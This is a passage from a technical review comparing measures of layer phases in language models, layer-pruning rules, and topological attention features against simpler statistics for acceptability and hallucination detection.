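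*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes a different pattern, in which dimension is typically inflated in shallow layers and tends to collapse in deeper ones. It uses GPT-2 medium, and each point is a single token sampled from a large body of text. Such token clouds can vary greatly at the input because the tokens differ. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) uses last tokens, which makes its setting closer to that of Cheng and colleagues.

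### Phases from deleting layers and from other measures

Geometric measures describe where the points are, while deleting a layer tests whether the model depends on it. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy after most of these changes. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had found in an earlier test that only the first layer was crucial.

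Lad and colleagues combined these tests with measurements of attention, neurons and intermediate predictions to propose four stages:

- **Detokenization:** the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, and attention is mostly local.
- **Feature engineering:** it builds up information about the context but makes little progress towards predicting the next token.
- **Prediction ensembling:** from about halfway, many components together turn this information into a prediction.
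- **Residual sharpening:** the last part of the network suppresses unlikely tokens.

They describe the boundaries as fuzzy and say stages can overlap. The evidence for the halfway boundary comes mainly from the intermediate predictions, since deleting a single layer does little damage on either side of it.

*Layer by Layer* (2025) combines several measures, including prompt entropy, which indicates how varied the token vectors within one prompt are. It finds an information bottleneck in the middle layers of generative models, and intermediate layers often give better features for other tasks than the final layer. This bottleneck is compatible with a peak in dimension because prompt entropy compares tokens within a prompt, while Cheng and colleagues compare the last tokens of different prompts. The tokens within each prompt can become more alike while the prompts become more varied.

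Another marker is curvature, which measures how sharply the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that average curvature in GPT-2 XL is lowest around layer 23 of 48. Near the same layer, the curvature at a token best predicts the model's uncertainty about the next token.

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the layers that best predict brain responses to language tend to have a high intrinsic dimension. They divide processing into two phases and report that the first takes up fewer layers as training continues. The boundary between the phases would then depend on how long a model has trained as well as on its depth.

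### Where the boundaries fall

The table expresses the reported layers as fractions of model depth. For the zigzag study, the plateau is the range of layers that its pruning rule selects.

| Source and measure | Models | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gardinazzi and colleagues, survival of loops | Four language models | Plateau from about 60% to 84–91%; final change from 91–94% |
| Cheng and colleagues, intrinsic dimension | Four language models | Peak from about 20% to 63% |
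| Cheng and colleagues, intrinsic dimension | OPT | Peak from about 53% to 72% |
| Valeriani and colleagues, intrinsic dimension | Protein models | Peak ends near 33% |
| Valeriani and colleagues, neighbourhood overlap | Protein models | Fast change ends near 40% |
| Valeriani and colleagues, intrinsic dimension | Image models | Minimum near 40% |
| Lad and colleagues, deletions and internal measures | GPT-2, Pythia and Phi | Changes after the first layer, near 50% and before the output |
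| *Layer by Layer*, prompt entropy | Generative models | Bottleneck in the middle layers |
| *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, curvature | GPT-2 XL | Minimum near 48% |

The boundaries range from about a third to almost three quarters of the depth, so "the middle layers" can refer to quite different parts of a network. Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia allow the fairest comparison, because both research groups studied the last token in these models. The dimension peak is mostly over by layer 20, and the zigzag plateau begins at layer 19 or 20, so intrinsic dimension already marks roughly the same boundary as the plateau.

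OPT would be a good test of whether this agreement is coincidental. If the zigzag plateau depends on the end of the dimension peak, it should begin around layer 23 in OPT, three or four layers later than in the other models.

Cheng and colleagues also use a simpler measure of continuity, information imbalance. For each prompt, they find its nearest neighbour at one layer and look up how that neighbour ranks by distance at another. The average rank, rescaled, is near 0 if neighbours stay close and near 1 if the two layers are unrelated. For each layer, they then count the consecutive later layers for which this value stays at or below 0.1. Their charts also show the largest possible count at each layer, which is limited by the number of layers remaining.

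This count dips during the dimension peak, so the neighbours in those layers predict the neighbours in fewer later layers. The dip is consistent with the zigzag curve for short-lived loops, which rises until the second half of the network. It is less consistent with the curve for long-lived loops, which peaks in the middle layers, but the ends of the network alone can produce such a peak.

Experiments with shuffled text give some evidence that zigzag persistence does not simply duplicate intrinsic dimension. Shuffling the words lowers intrinsic dimension throughout the network, but Gardinazzi and colleagues find that in Llama 3 it lowers inter-layer persistence mainly in the second half. The two experiments used different texts, so the comparison would be more convincing if both measures were computed on the same point clouds.

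### Estimating dimension from H0 bars

For ordinary barcodes, some overlap with intrinsic dimension is unavoidable. Suppose n points evenly fill a region with d dimensions. Each point has about 1/n of the volume to itself, so the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to n^(−1/d). The minimum spanning tree has n − 1 edges of roughly this length, so the total length of the finite H0 bars grows as

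$$L(n)\;\propto\; n\cdot n^{-1/d}=n^{(d-1)/d}$$

A researcher can therefore compute L for several sample sizes and plot log L against log n. If the slope is s, the dimension is 1/(1 − s). Gardinazzi and colleagues credit Magai and Ayzenberg with introducing this kind of estimate, called persistent homology dimension, for the internal representations of convolutional networks.

The method becomes less precise as the dimension rises, because a small change in the slope then changes the estimate more. For example, a slope of 0.90 gives a dimension of 10, and a slope of 0.92 gives 12.5.

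The same relationship affects comparisons between layers. When n points evenly fill a d-dimensional ball, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about n^(−1/d) times the radius. For 500 points, that is 0.54 of the radius in 10 dimensions and 0.73 in 20. If the dimension rises from 10 to 20 between layers, the H0 bars therefore become about a third longer relative to the cloud's radius, even if the points have not split into new groups. A study that reports longer H0 bars at some depth should check whether the intrinsic dimension also rises there.

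This argument does not apply to the zigzag descriptors, which count surviving loops in a nearest-neighbour graph and ignore bar lengths. Their overlap with dimension has to be measured.

### Removing blocks of five layers

Gardinazzi and colleagues tested their phases by removing five consecutive layers at a time, moving the block two layers deeper at each step. They scored the shortened models on Winogrande, in which a model decides which of two options a sentence refers to. Removing early layers brought accuracy close to chance. Accuracy rose as the block moved through the middle layers, then stayed near its maximum until the block neared the output, where it fell again.

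The safest layers to remove are thus in the later part of the network rather than at its centre. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed at chance when the removed block was in the range where inter-layer persistence is still rising, and was highest when the block was near the top of the persistence curve. Mistral and Llama 3 also lost accuracy when the block included certain layers shortly before the final phase.

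Much of this pattern would appear without phases. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) point out that each layer builds on the output of earlier ones. Removing an early layer therefore changes the input to most of the network, while removing a late one changes the input to only a few layers. This explains why the damage shrinks with depth, but not why it increases again at the end.

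The block test, which removes five neighbouring layers at once, also reveals a dependence that single deletions miss. Lad and colleagues could remove almost any one middle layer with little loss in performance, apparently because the remaining layers compensate. When five neighbouring layers are gone, the remaining layers have more to compensate for.

### Choosing which layers to prune

Pruning means removing parts of a trained model to make it smaller and faster. Gardinazzi and colleagues compute inter-layer persistence with more weight on nearby layers, which favours short-lived loops. They then prune every layer whose value is within 10% of the maximum.

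In the real models, the rule selects a block in the later part of the network, and effects at the ends of the network do not explain this. If loops survived equally well everywhere, with the survival rate from the earlier calculation and α = −1, the rule would select every position except the first and the last.

They compared their rule with two simpler ones. Gromov and colleagues measure the angle between a last token's hidden state before and after a block of n layers:

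$$d\left(x^{(\ell)},x^{(\ell+n)}\right)=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if it turns by a right angle. The method averages this distance over many texts and removes the block of layers with the smallest average. Block influence is calculated for each layer separately, as one minus the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, and the layers with the lowest scores are removed first.

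Gardinazzi and colleagues set both simpler rules to remove as many layers as the zigzag rule had. The two rules selected the same layers, so they share one column in the table. Each group of three scores gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the intact model, the zigzag-pruned model and the model pruned by the simpler rules. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a short passage.

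| Model | Zigzag | Simpler rules | MMLU | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20–27 | 21–28 | 45.7 / 37.4 / 44.0 | 58.5 / 44.7 / 42.8 | 74.4 / 68.7 / 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–28 | 20–28 | 65.1 / 53.4 / 53.4 | 61.4 / 41.6 / 41.6 | 77.1 / 70.0 / 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 20–29 | 19–28 | 62.4 / 53.2 / 38.2 | 62.8 / 36.7 / 34.5 | 77.4 / 66.5 / 63.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 19–29 | 18–28 | – | 49.7 / 31.4 / 35.0 | 63.3 / 55.7 / 58.1 |

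The zigzag block is one layer earlier in Llama 2, one layer later in Mistral and Pythia, and identical in Llama 3. A consistent indexing error, such as numbering layers from 0 instead of 1 or assigning a hidden state to a layer's input instead of its output, can't explain these differences because it would shift every block in the same direction. The scores for Llama 3 are also identical, which confirms that both procedures removed the same layers from it.

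Both measures indicate little change when a block of layers barely moves any prompt, because each prompt keeps its direction and its neighbours. They would disagree if a block rotated the whole cloud of prompts, since the rotation would preserve every neighbour and loop but the angular distance could be large. The two measures select nearly identical layers, which suggests that such rotations rarely matter in the layers that are candidates for pruning.

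Under both rules, Mistral loses more than two thirds of its advantage over random guessing, which scores 25% on HellaSwag. Gromov and colleagues also report that removing any number of layers hurts performance on this benchmark.

### Why one layer can change the MMLU score

For Llama 2, the zigzag rule and the simpler rules all remove layers 21 to 27. The zigzag rule also removes layer 20, while the simpler rules remove layer 28, and this difference accounts for the 6.6-point gap on MMLU. For Mistral, the zigzag rule removes layer 29 where the simpler rules remove layer 19, and the zigzag-pruned model scores 15 points higher.

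MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points, and the gaps between the pruned models are real. They are poor evidence about the pruning rules, though, because removing the later block gives the higher score in both models, and the zigzag rule selected the later block in only one of them.

Mistral may be so sensitive because removing ten of its 32 layers, or 31%, brings it close to the point where accuracy collapses. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy stays fairly flat as they remove layers, then suddenly drops to chance at about 35% of the layers for Mistral and 45–55% for the Llama 2 family. One badly chosen layer could therefore be enough to cause the drop in Mistral. This explanation is weaker for Llama 2, which loses only 25% of its layers.

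The answer format may also contribute to the MMLU gap. MMLU, CommonsenseQA and the Chinese benchmark CMMLU usually require the model to choose a letter. In both Llama 2 and Mistral, removing the later block gives the better score on all three. On CommonsenseQA, the scores are 52.8 against 38.4 for Llama 2 and 62.3 against 30.6 for Mistral. On HellaSwag and Winogrande, where scoring usually compares the probabilities of whole phrases, the gaps are at most 2.7 points for these models, and removing the later block isn't always better. Layers 19 and 20 may therefore help connect an answer with its letter. If so, the MMLU gap is weak evidence of how much knowledge survives pruning.

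A more informative test would score every block of the same length. Llama 2 has only 25 blocks of eight consecutive layers. The results would show whether either rule finds the best block, and whether inter-layer persistence predicts the scores of the other blocks better than angular distance does. Gromov and colleagues also tested removing the deepest layers except the last and then briefly retraining the model. This simpler rule did nearly as well as choosing the block by angular distance, so any new rule should beat it too.

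### Pruning results from 2026

In their 2026 paper, Gardinazzi and colleagues report that removing blocks with high inter-layer persistence maintains MMLU accuracy in Llama-3.1 and Phi-4. They report the same trend in OSS-20B, which is more sensitive to pruning. This extends the result to newer models, but the abstract includes no comparison with angular distance or block influence.

*Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies zigzag persistence to models that process images and text. It treats token vectors as the points and gives more weight to long-lived features. A cloud of tokens may behave differently from a cloud of prompts, so the method needs its own comparison with simpler rules.

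Gardinazzi and colleagues argue that zigzag persistence has an advantage because it follows the whole network instead of comparing two layers at a time. But a global view does not necessarily help with pruning. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) scores each layer by how much a different global measure changes when that layer is left out, and finds that block influence is better at ranking layers for removal. The paper's explanation is that pruning is a local, task-specific change, while its measure describes the accumulated state of the whole network.

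### What only zigzag persistence measures

Angular distance tracks each prompt separately, and neighbourhood overlap tracks pairs of prompts. Zigzag persistence tracks relations among four or more prompts, which can change in ways that pairwise comparisons do not detect.

Suppose eight prompts form two separate squares with eight links in total, and two links break at the next layer. If both broken links belong to the same square, the other square's loop survives. If each square loses one link, and no solid triangles provide a detour, neither loop survives. In both cases 75% of the links remain, so we cannot distinguish the two cases by counting shared links.

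A hole can also outlast all the links that first surrounded it, because detours through solid triangles can replace broken links. The first and last layers of its bar may then share none of the links around the hole, so comparing the two layers directly would make it seem that nothing had lasted.

The reported phases may not depend on this property. Gardinazzi and colleagues also removed the shortest links from their graphs so that the prompts formed hundreds of separate components. The survival curve for these components had a similar shape to the one for loops. Components still involve groups of prompts, but the result suggests that the broad pattern does not require loops.

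Researchers could test whether loops add information to the simpler measures by comparing blocks of layers that have the same neighbourhood overlap and angular distance but different rates of loop survival. If removing the blocks where more loops survive consistently did less damage, then loop survival, which reflects continuity among several prompts, would help predict the damage beyond what the simpler measures can.

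## Attention topology compared with simpler attention statistics and probes

The average entropy of an attention map takes far less computation than its barcode, and both come from the same attention weights. A barcode is worth computing only if it contains useful information that simpler summaries miss.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison of two sets of features requires the same attention maps, the same type of classifier, and the same training and test texts. Much of the work on attention topology instead compares topological features with BERT's output vector. That changes both the input and the method of summarising it, so a gain may come from using attention maps rather than from their topology.

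The direct way to test whether topology adds anything to simpler attention statistics is to train one classifier on the statistics and another on the statistics plus topological features, then compare them on new texts. Comparing the two feature sets separately does not answer this, even under matched conditions. Suppose the statistics classify 80% of texts correctly and the topological features 78%. If the topological classifier fails on the same texts and a few more, topology adds nothing. If it fails on different texts, a classifier with both sets might reach 85%. Because the combined classifier has more features, a useful control is to train another on the statistics plus the same number of topological features taken from other, randomly chosen texts.

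The 2021 results of Kushnareva and colleagues on machine-written text give a rough test of whether topological features add to simpler ones. Adding threshold counts and barcode features to non-topological features, the distances to attention patterns, raised accuracy by 2.3 points on web texts, 0.1 on reviews and 1.3 on news. The gain on web texts is probably too large to be chance. But it may not come from topology, because the threshold counts include the number of edges, which measures only how many weights exceed a cut-off.

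### Barcodes against four plain statistics

In *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, AlMarri compares H0 features with plain statistics from the same maps. The maps come from a BERT model fine-tuned for one epoch on the English acceptability dataset CoLA. The H0 set has 1,440 features, and the plain statistics are four averages per head, or 576 features:

- the entropy of each row, which is high when a token spreads its attention evenly
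- the weight each token puts on itself
- the largest weight in each row
- the absolute difference between the two weights of each pair of tokens

Each set is the input to a logistic regression with the same settings, trained on 8,517 sentences. AlMarri removed test sentences that also appeared in BERT's training data. The table gives the MCC with its 95% interval.

| Input | In-domain (521 sentences) | Out-of-domain (497 sentences) |
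|---|---|---|
| H0 features | 0.585 (0.508 to 0.661) | 0.438 (0.352 to 0.519) |
| Plain statistics | 0.639 (0.562 to 0.708) | 0.508 (0.425 to 0.583) |
| BERT's own predictions | 0.599 (0.525 to 0.674) | 0.545 (0.464 to 0.623) |
| Sentence length | 0 | 0 |

Overlapping intervals are a poor guide to whether the methods differ, because all of them were tested on the same sentences. AlMarri therefore also resampled the sentences and calculated the difference between methods on each sample. Out of domain, topology minus statistics is −0.070 (interval −0.140 to 0.001), and topology minus BERT is −0.107 (interval −0.174 to −0.041). In domain, the intervals for both differences include zero.

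The interval for topology minus statistics includes zero, but it narrowly excluded zero (−0.148 to −0.002) when AlMarri removed two sentences with inconsistent annotations. Either way, any advantage of H0 over the plain statistics out of domain is likely to be very small, while a sizeable disadvantage remains possible.

The true uncertainty may be larger, because the out-of-domain sentences come from only six publications, one of which supplies 210 of them. When AlMarri resampled whole publications instead of sentences, the interval for BERT widened from 0.464–0.623 to 0.290–0.673. The same calculation was impossible for the difference between the topology and statistics classifiers, because the records contain only their total scores. Nobody can recompute the comparison either, because the features and predictions are missing.

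The experiment covers one dataset, one BERT model and one fit for each set of features. It uses the same regularisation (the penalty on large classifier weights) for both sets, which may favour either the set of 576 features or the set of 1,440. It also does not test a classifier that combines both sets, so adding H0 to the statistics might still improve the results.

Part of the gap may come from how the graph is built, before any topological features are computed. The graph leaves out self-attention, and averaging the two directions of attention removes asymmetry, but the simpler statistics measure both. AlMarri does not claim that these losses explain the result. Giving both classifiers the self-attention and asymmetry features would show whether they do.

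### Whether richer topology would do better

AlMarri tested only H0, so the result may not extend to loops, directed features or the larger feature sets with which Cherniavskii and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues reported gains. However, those gains are over BERT itself, not over plain attention statistics, and the larger sets include edge counts and distances to attention patterns. Cherniavskii and colleagues also note that their features can be strongly correlated and that the number of tokens influences their classifier.

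Perez and Reinauer compared three kinds of barcode on CoLA after fine-tuning BERT for different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), which gives some idea of how much loops and direction contribute. The table shows the MCC for each, with the undirected graphs symmetrised using the maximum.

| Epochs | BERT | Plain graph | Triangles filled in | Directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.552 | 0.532 |
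| 10 | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.591 | 0.577 |
| 20 | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.593 | 0.583 |

Filling in triangles adds at most 0.013 to the score of the plain graph, and the directed version scores slightly lower. The best topological classifier's lead over BERT shrinks from 0.034 to 0.002 as BERT trains for longer, so part of the early lead is due to BERT being undertrained. These figures suggest that simply adding H1 would not change AlMarri's result much, though a classifier that doesn't rely on persistence images might benefit more from loops or direction.

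### Six kinds of attention features in generative models

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) offers a broader comparison of six kinds of attention features, using the same type of logistic regression for each. It covers four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of factual questions and mathematical problems, for a total of 28 model-dataset pairs.

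The topological method is the prompt–response divergence of Bazarova and colleagues, which measures how strongly a spanning tree attaches the answer to the prompt. A simpler relative is the lookback ratio. For a response token, let p be its average weight on a prompt token and r its average weight on a response token. The ratio is

$$\frac{r}{p+r}$$

Averaging corrects for the lengths of the prompt and response. If a token puts 0.8 of its attention on 40 prompt tokens and 0.2 on 10 response tokens, both averages are 0.02 and the ratio is 0.5.

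Binkowski and colleagues (2026) propose SinkProbe, a detector that uses sink scores. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens. SinkProbe keeps only the highest scores in each head, whichever tokens they belong to.

The table gives averages and counts calculated from the published AUROC scores. The last column gives the number of pairs, out of 28, in which the divergence scores higher than the other method.

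| Features | Mean AUROC | Divergence higher |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sink scores | 0.824 | 3 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.812 | 15 |
| Topological divergence | 0.812 | – |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.805 | 20 |
| Average log of self-attention | 0.794 | 22 |
| Eigenvalues of the attention map | 0.786 | 26 |

The divergence and the lookback ratio perform equally well on average. Many of the individual gaps are smaller than the variation between the five cross-validation folds. The 28 pairs are also not independent, because the models answered the same questions. The sink scores lead by a small but fairly consistent margin.

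The comparison puts the divergence at a disadvantage in two ways. Bazarova and colleagues designed it for answers based on retrieved documents, but at least five of the seven datasets include no such documents. It also gives only one number per head, while SinkProbe uses ten, or 6,720 features in total for Llama 3.2 3B. SinkProbe does noticeably worse with one sink score per head than with a few.

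The divergence and the sink scores also overlap, because in a head with a strong enough sink, the divergence per response token depends only on the weight on the first token. Binkowski and colleagues (2026) argue that links to sinks are likely to enter the spanning tree. The tree can add different information in heads with weak sinks, where response tokens attach to the prompt through one another. The study does not combine the features, so it cannot show whether this helps.

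### What the Laplacian eigenvalues contain

Eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian matrix seem closer to topology than averages do, because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected components in an ordinary undirected graph. But the version in the table works differently.

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, define the Laplacian as D − A, where A is the attention map and D is a diagonal matrix. Each entry of D is the average attention a token receives. The causal mask makes the whole matrix triangular, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. For token i of n, the eigenvalue is therefore

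$$\lambda_i=\frac{1}{n-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{n}A_{ui}-A_{ii}$$

This is the token's sink score minus its self-attention, so computing it doesn't require analyzing the whole graph. By the same argument, the eigenvalues of the attention map itself are just the self-attention weights.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is 1, and subtracting that means its eigenvalue can never be positive. In the earlier four-token map with a strong sink, the later tokens put 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 of their attention on the first. The eigenvalues are −0.275, −0.067, 0.05 and 0, so the sink has the lowest value. The method keeps only the largest eigenvalues, so in a long text it may discard the main sink. This could be one reason why unadjusted sink scores do better.

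Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found that the Laplacian eigenvalues beat both the log of self-attention and the eigenvalues of the attention map in 14 of 18 model-dataset pairs. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the Laplacian eigenvalues reached an AUROC of 0.889 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.842 and 0.843 for the other two. These scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the number of eigenvalues that gave the best result and describe only a training and a test set.

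Other papers use the name for different features. *CHORD* (2026), which trains detectors on one model and tests them on another, first symmetrises the map and then takes the smallest non-trivial eigenvalues. These eigenvalues depend on how well connected the graph is. Dahlem and colleagues argue that the method cannot detect the direction of attention because its features come from a symmetrised map. That applies to the version in *CHORD* but not to the formula above, which uses the unsymmetrised map and measures attention received, not given.

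### Entropy and self-attention under a topological name

Some papers use "topological" features that involve neither components nor loops. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) start from Forman–Ricci curvature, a measure of how much an edge acts as a bottleneck. Computing it in full is slow, so they replace it with two simpler quantities. These are the entropy of each head's attention and "outgoingness", which is the total attention that an edge's two tokens give to other tokens.

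Because each row sums to 1, the outgoingness of an edge between tokens u and v is 2 − A_uu − A_vv, which depends only on the diagonal of the attention map. The detector therefore uses two of the four quantities in AlMarri's plain baseline, entropy and self-attention, but it summarizes self-attention with percentiles instead of an average.

The simple features beat Laplacian eigenvalues in 15 of 16 settings, by an average of 2.9 AUROC points. The settings combine four models, two question datasets and two sampling temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA at the lower temperature, the simple features score 85.3 and the eigenvalues score 80.5. GPT-4 supplied the labels, which were correct for 87% to 92% of a manually checked sample.

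Jalilifard and colleagues also add their features one group at a time, which is the right way to test whether a group adds information. Adding entropy to the outgoingness features raises the AUROC by 0.4 to 1.7 points in all 16 settings, though they report no intervals for these gains. Repeating the procedure with barcode features added last would answer the question that AlMarri's experiment leaves open.

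Their measurements also show that a single rule may not work for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention tends to be more spread out in hallucinated answers, whereas in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, hallucinated answers are associated with more self-attention in most heads.

### A combined test on reasoning steps

Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, test barcode features together with a simpler baseline, but on sentence embeddings. They split written solutions to competition mathematics problems into steps and use a separate model to turn each step into a vector, so the barcode features are not computed from the attention maps or hidden states of the model that solved the problem.

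Linear regression on 180 solutions from each of eight models predicts how closely each solution matches an expert's. The baseline uses six graph measures, such as average path length and the number of loops in the sequence of steps. The topological set has 28 summaries of H0 and H1 barcodes. R², the share of variation explained, averages 0.064 for the graph measures, 0.236 for the topological summaries and 0.270 for the two sets combined.

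More features always raise R² on the data used to fit the regression. With 180 solutions, 28 features of pure noise would give an R² of about 0.16. Adjusted R² corrects for this, and it averages 0.032 for the graph measures, 0.112 for topology and 0.118 for the two combined. Adding topology to the graph measures therefore improves the fit, but most of that improvement is already there with topology alone. By an F-test calculated from the published values, the gain from adding topology is significant in four of the eight models.

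This is the clearest evidence for barcodes among the combined tests, but its baseline is weak. The graph measures explain very little, and they don't include the number of steps, which affects many barcode summaries. The study also fits and evaluates each regression on the same solutions. A test on new problems, with the number of steps in the baseline, would be more convincing.

### Probes on hidden states and their controls

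A linear probe on hidden states is another demanding baseline, because hidden states contain information from the value vectors that attention maps lack. The frozen BERT baseline of Cherniavskii and colleagues uses only one output vector, so it is weaker than the averaged hidden states in the HuBERT study of Tulchinskii and colleagues. In the HuBERT study, attention features that include H0 did slightly better than the averaged hidden states on emotion recognition but much worse on speaker verification.

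For hallucination detection, Jalilifard and colleagues compare their entropy and self-attention features with EigenScore, which samples several answers and measures how much their hidden states vary. Their features beat EigenScore in 14 of 16 settings. But because EigenScore measures consistency between answers, this result is little evidence of how a trained probe on the same hidden states would perform.

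A probe's accuracy can also mislead, because a flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of reading information that the model has already organised. Control tasks measure this risk. In a typical one, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The labels have no linguistic meaning, but words recur in the test data, so a probe can succeed by memorising each word's label. If a probe scores 90% on parts of speech and 85% on random labels, most of its accuracy may come from memorisation. Scores of 88% and 55% would be better evidence that the model encodes parts of speech.

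A control for attention features needs random labels tied to something that recurs across sentences. Whole sentences rarely recur, so if each had its own random label, a probe could only guess on new data. One option is to assign a random label to each sentence length. The H0 features determine the exact number of tokens, so a sufficiently flexible classifier could do well on this control without detecting any grammatical structure. AlMarri's length baseline instead tests whether length predicts acceptability. In that dataset, a linear classifier using only length does no better than always giving the same answer.

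### Thousands of features, hundreds of texts

A linear classifier with p features can usually memorise any labelling of up to p + 1 texts, even a random one. For AlMarri's H0 features, this limit is 1,441 sentences, well below the 8,517 used for training, but many hallucination datasets are much smaller.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) use 80% of each dataset for training, which leaves at most about 650 answers, and compress their features to 512 dimensions. A linear classifier with 512 features can separate almost any random labelling of 650 texts, although regularisation discourages it from doing so. The effect is visible in their results for Llama 3.2 3B at the lower sampling temperature:

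| Features and dataset | Training AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention eigenvalues, TruthfulQA | 0.963 | 0.688 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues, TruthfulQA | 0.895 | 0.743 |
| Attention eigenvalues, TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.788 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues, TriviaQA | 0.852 | 0.826 |

TriviaQA has nearly 8,000 questions, and its gaps are much smaller. TruthfulQA scores also vary with the choice of test questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Laplacian eigenvalues scored 0.829 on a single split in the 2025 study and averaged 0.757 over five splits in the 2026 study, with a standard deviation of 0.068. The two studies may have generated the answers differently, but with that much variation across splits, a lead of one or two points on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that one method is better.

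Correlated features make it harder to tell which heads matter. When Binkowski and colleagues (2026) trained a version of SinkProbe that favours using few features, it kept only 58 of 6,720 features for Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA. Such a classifier often picks one feature from a correlated group and drops the rest, so the dropped features may be just as informative. SHAP, another method of rating features, spread importance more widely.

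Removing features can help. With BERT fine-tuned for four epochs, Perez and Reinauer's topological classifier had an MCC of 0.539 with all 144 heads, 0.582 with the best 30 and 0.560 with the best two. After 20 epochs, 30 heads no longer did better than all 144. The gain at four epochs may reflect less overfitting, or it may be chance, since they tried eight different numbers of heads.

### Removing heads from the model itself

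The pruning experiments of Perez and Reinauer leave BERT itself intact, so they cannot show which heads BERT needs.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) tests this directly, though its importance score is not topological. It removes heads from BERT and from a translation model, 10% at a time, starting with the least important, and measures the model's own performance. Performance eventually drops sharply, which shows that the remaining heads matter. Removing half of BERT's heads makes the model up to 17.5% faster.

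The same procedure could test a topological ranking. A researcher would remove the ten heads that the barcode classifier relies on most and measure how well BERT itself then classifies sentences by acceptability. Many of BERT's heads can be removed with little effect on performance, so the researcher should compare the result with removing ten random heads from the same layers, and also with removing ten heads chosen by entropy. If performance fell most when the heads chosen by barcode were removed, the barcodes would have captured something about BERT's function that entropy had missed.

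Work on individual neurons comes closer to this test. According to Tan and colleagues, Balderas and colleagues (2025) used persistent homology to rate the importance of neurons in BERT, and compressed the model considerably while maintaining its performance. This shows that a topological criterion can find dispensable parts, but not whether it finds them better than a simple criterion, such as the size of a neuron's weights.

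### The comparisons side by side

| Source | What was compared | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kushnareva and colleagues | Pattern distances with and without counts and barcodes | Human and machine text, BERT | Combined set better by 0.1 to 2.3 points |
| AlMarri | H0 and four plain statistics | Acceptability, BERT | Statistics ahead, 0.508 to 0.438 out of domain; interval just includes zero |
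| AlMarri | H0 and BERT's predictions | Acceptability, BERT | BERT ahead out of domain, 0.545 to 0.438 |
| Perez and Reinauer | Filled triangles and plain graph | Acceptability, BERT | Filled triangles ahead by 0.002 to 0.013 |
| Tulchinskii and colleagues | Attention features including H0, and averaged hidden states | Speech, HuBERT | Attention ahead on emotions, hidden states on speaker verification |
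| Binkowski and colleagues (2026) | Topological divergence and Laplacian eigenvalues | Hallucinations, four models | Divergence ahead in 20 of 28 pairs |
| Binkowski and colleagues (2026) | Topological divergence and lookback ratio | Hallucinations, four models | Level on average |
| Binkowski and colleagues (2026) | Topological divergence and sink scores | Hallucinations, four models | Sink scores ahead on average; divergence higher in 3 of 28 pairs |
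| Jalilifard and colleagues | Entropy and self-attention, and Laplacian eigenvalues | Hallucinations, four models | Entropy and self-attention ahead in 15 of 16 settings |
| Tan and colleagues | Graph measures with and without barcodes | Embedded reasoning steps, eight models | Combined set better, significantly in four models |
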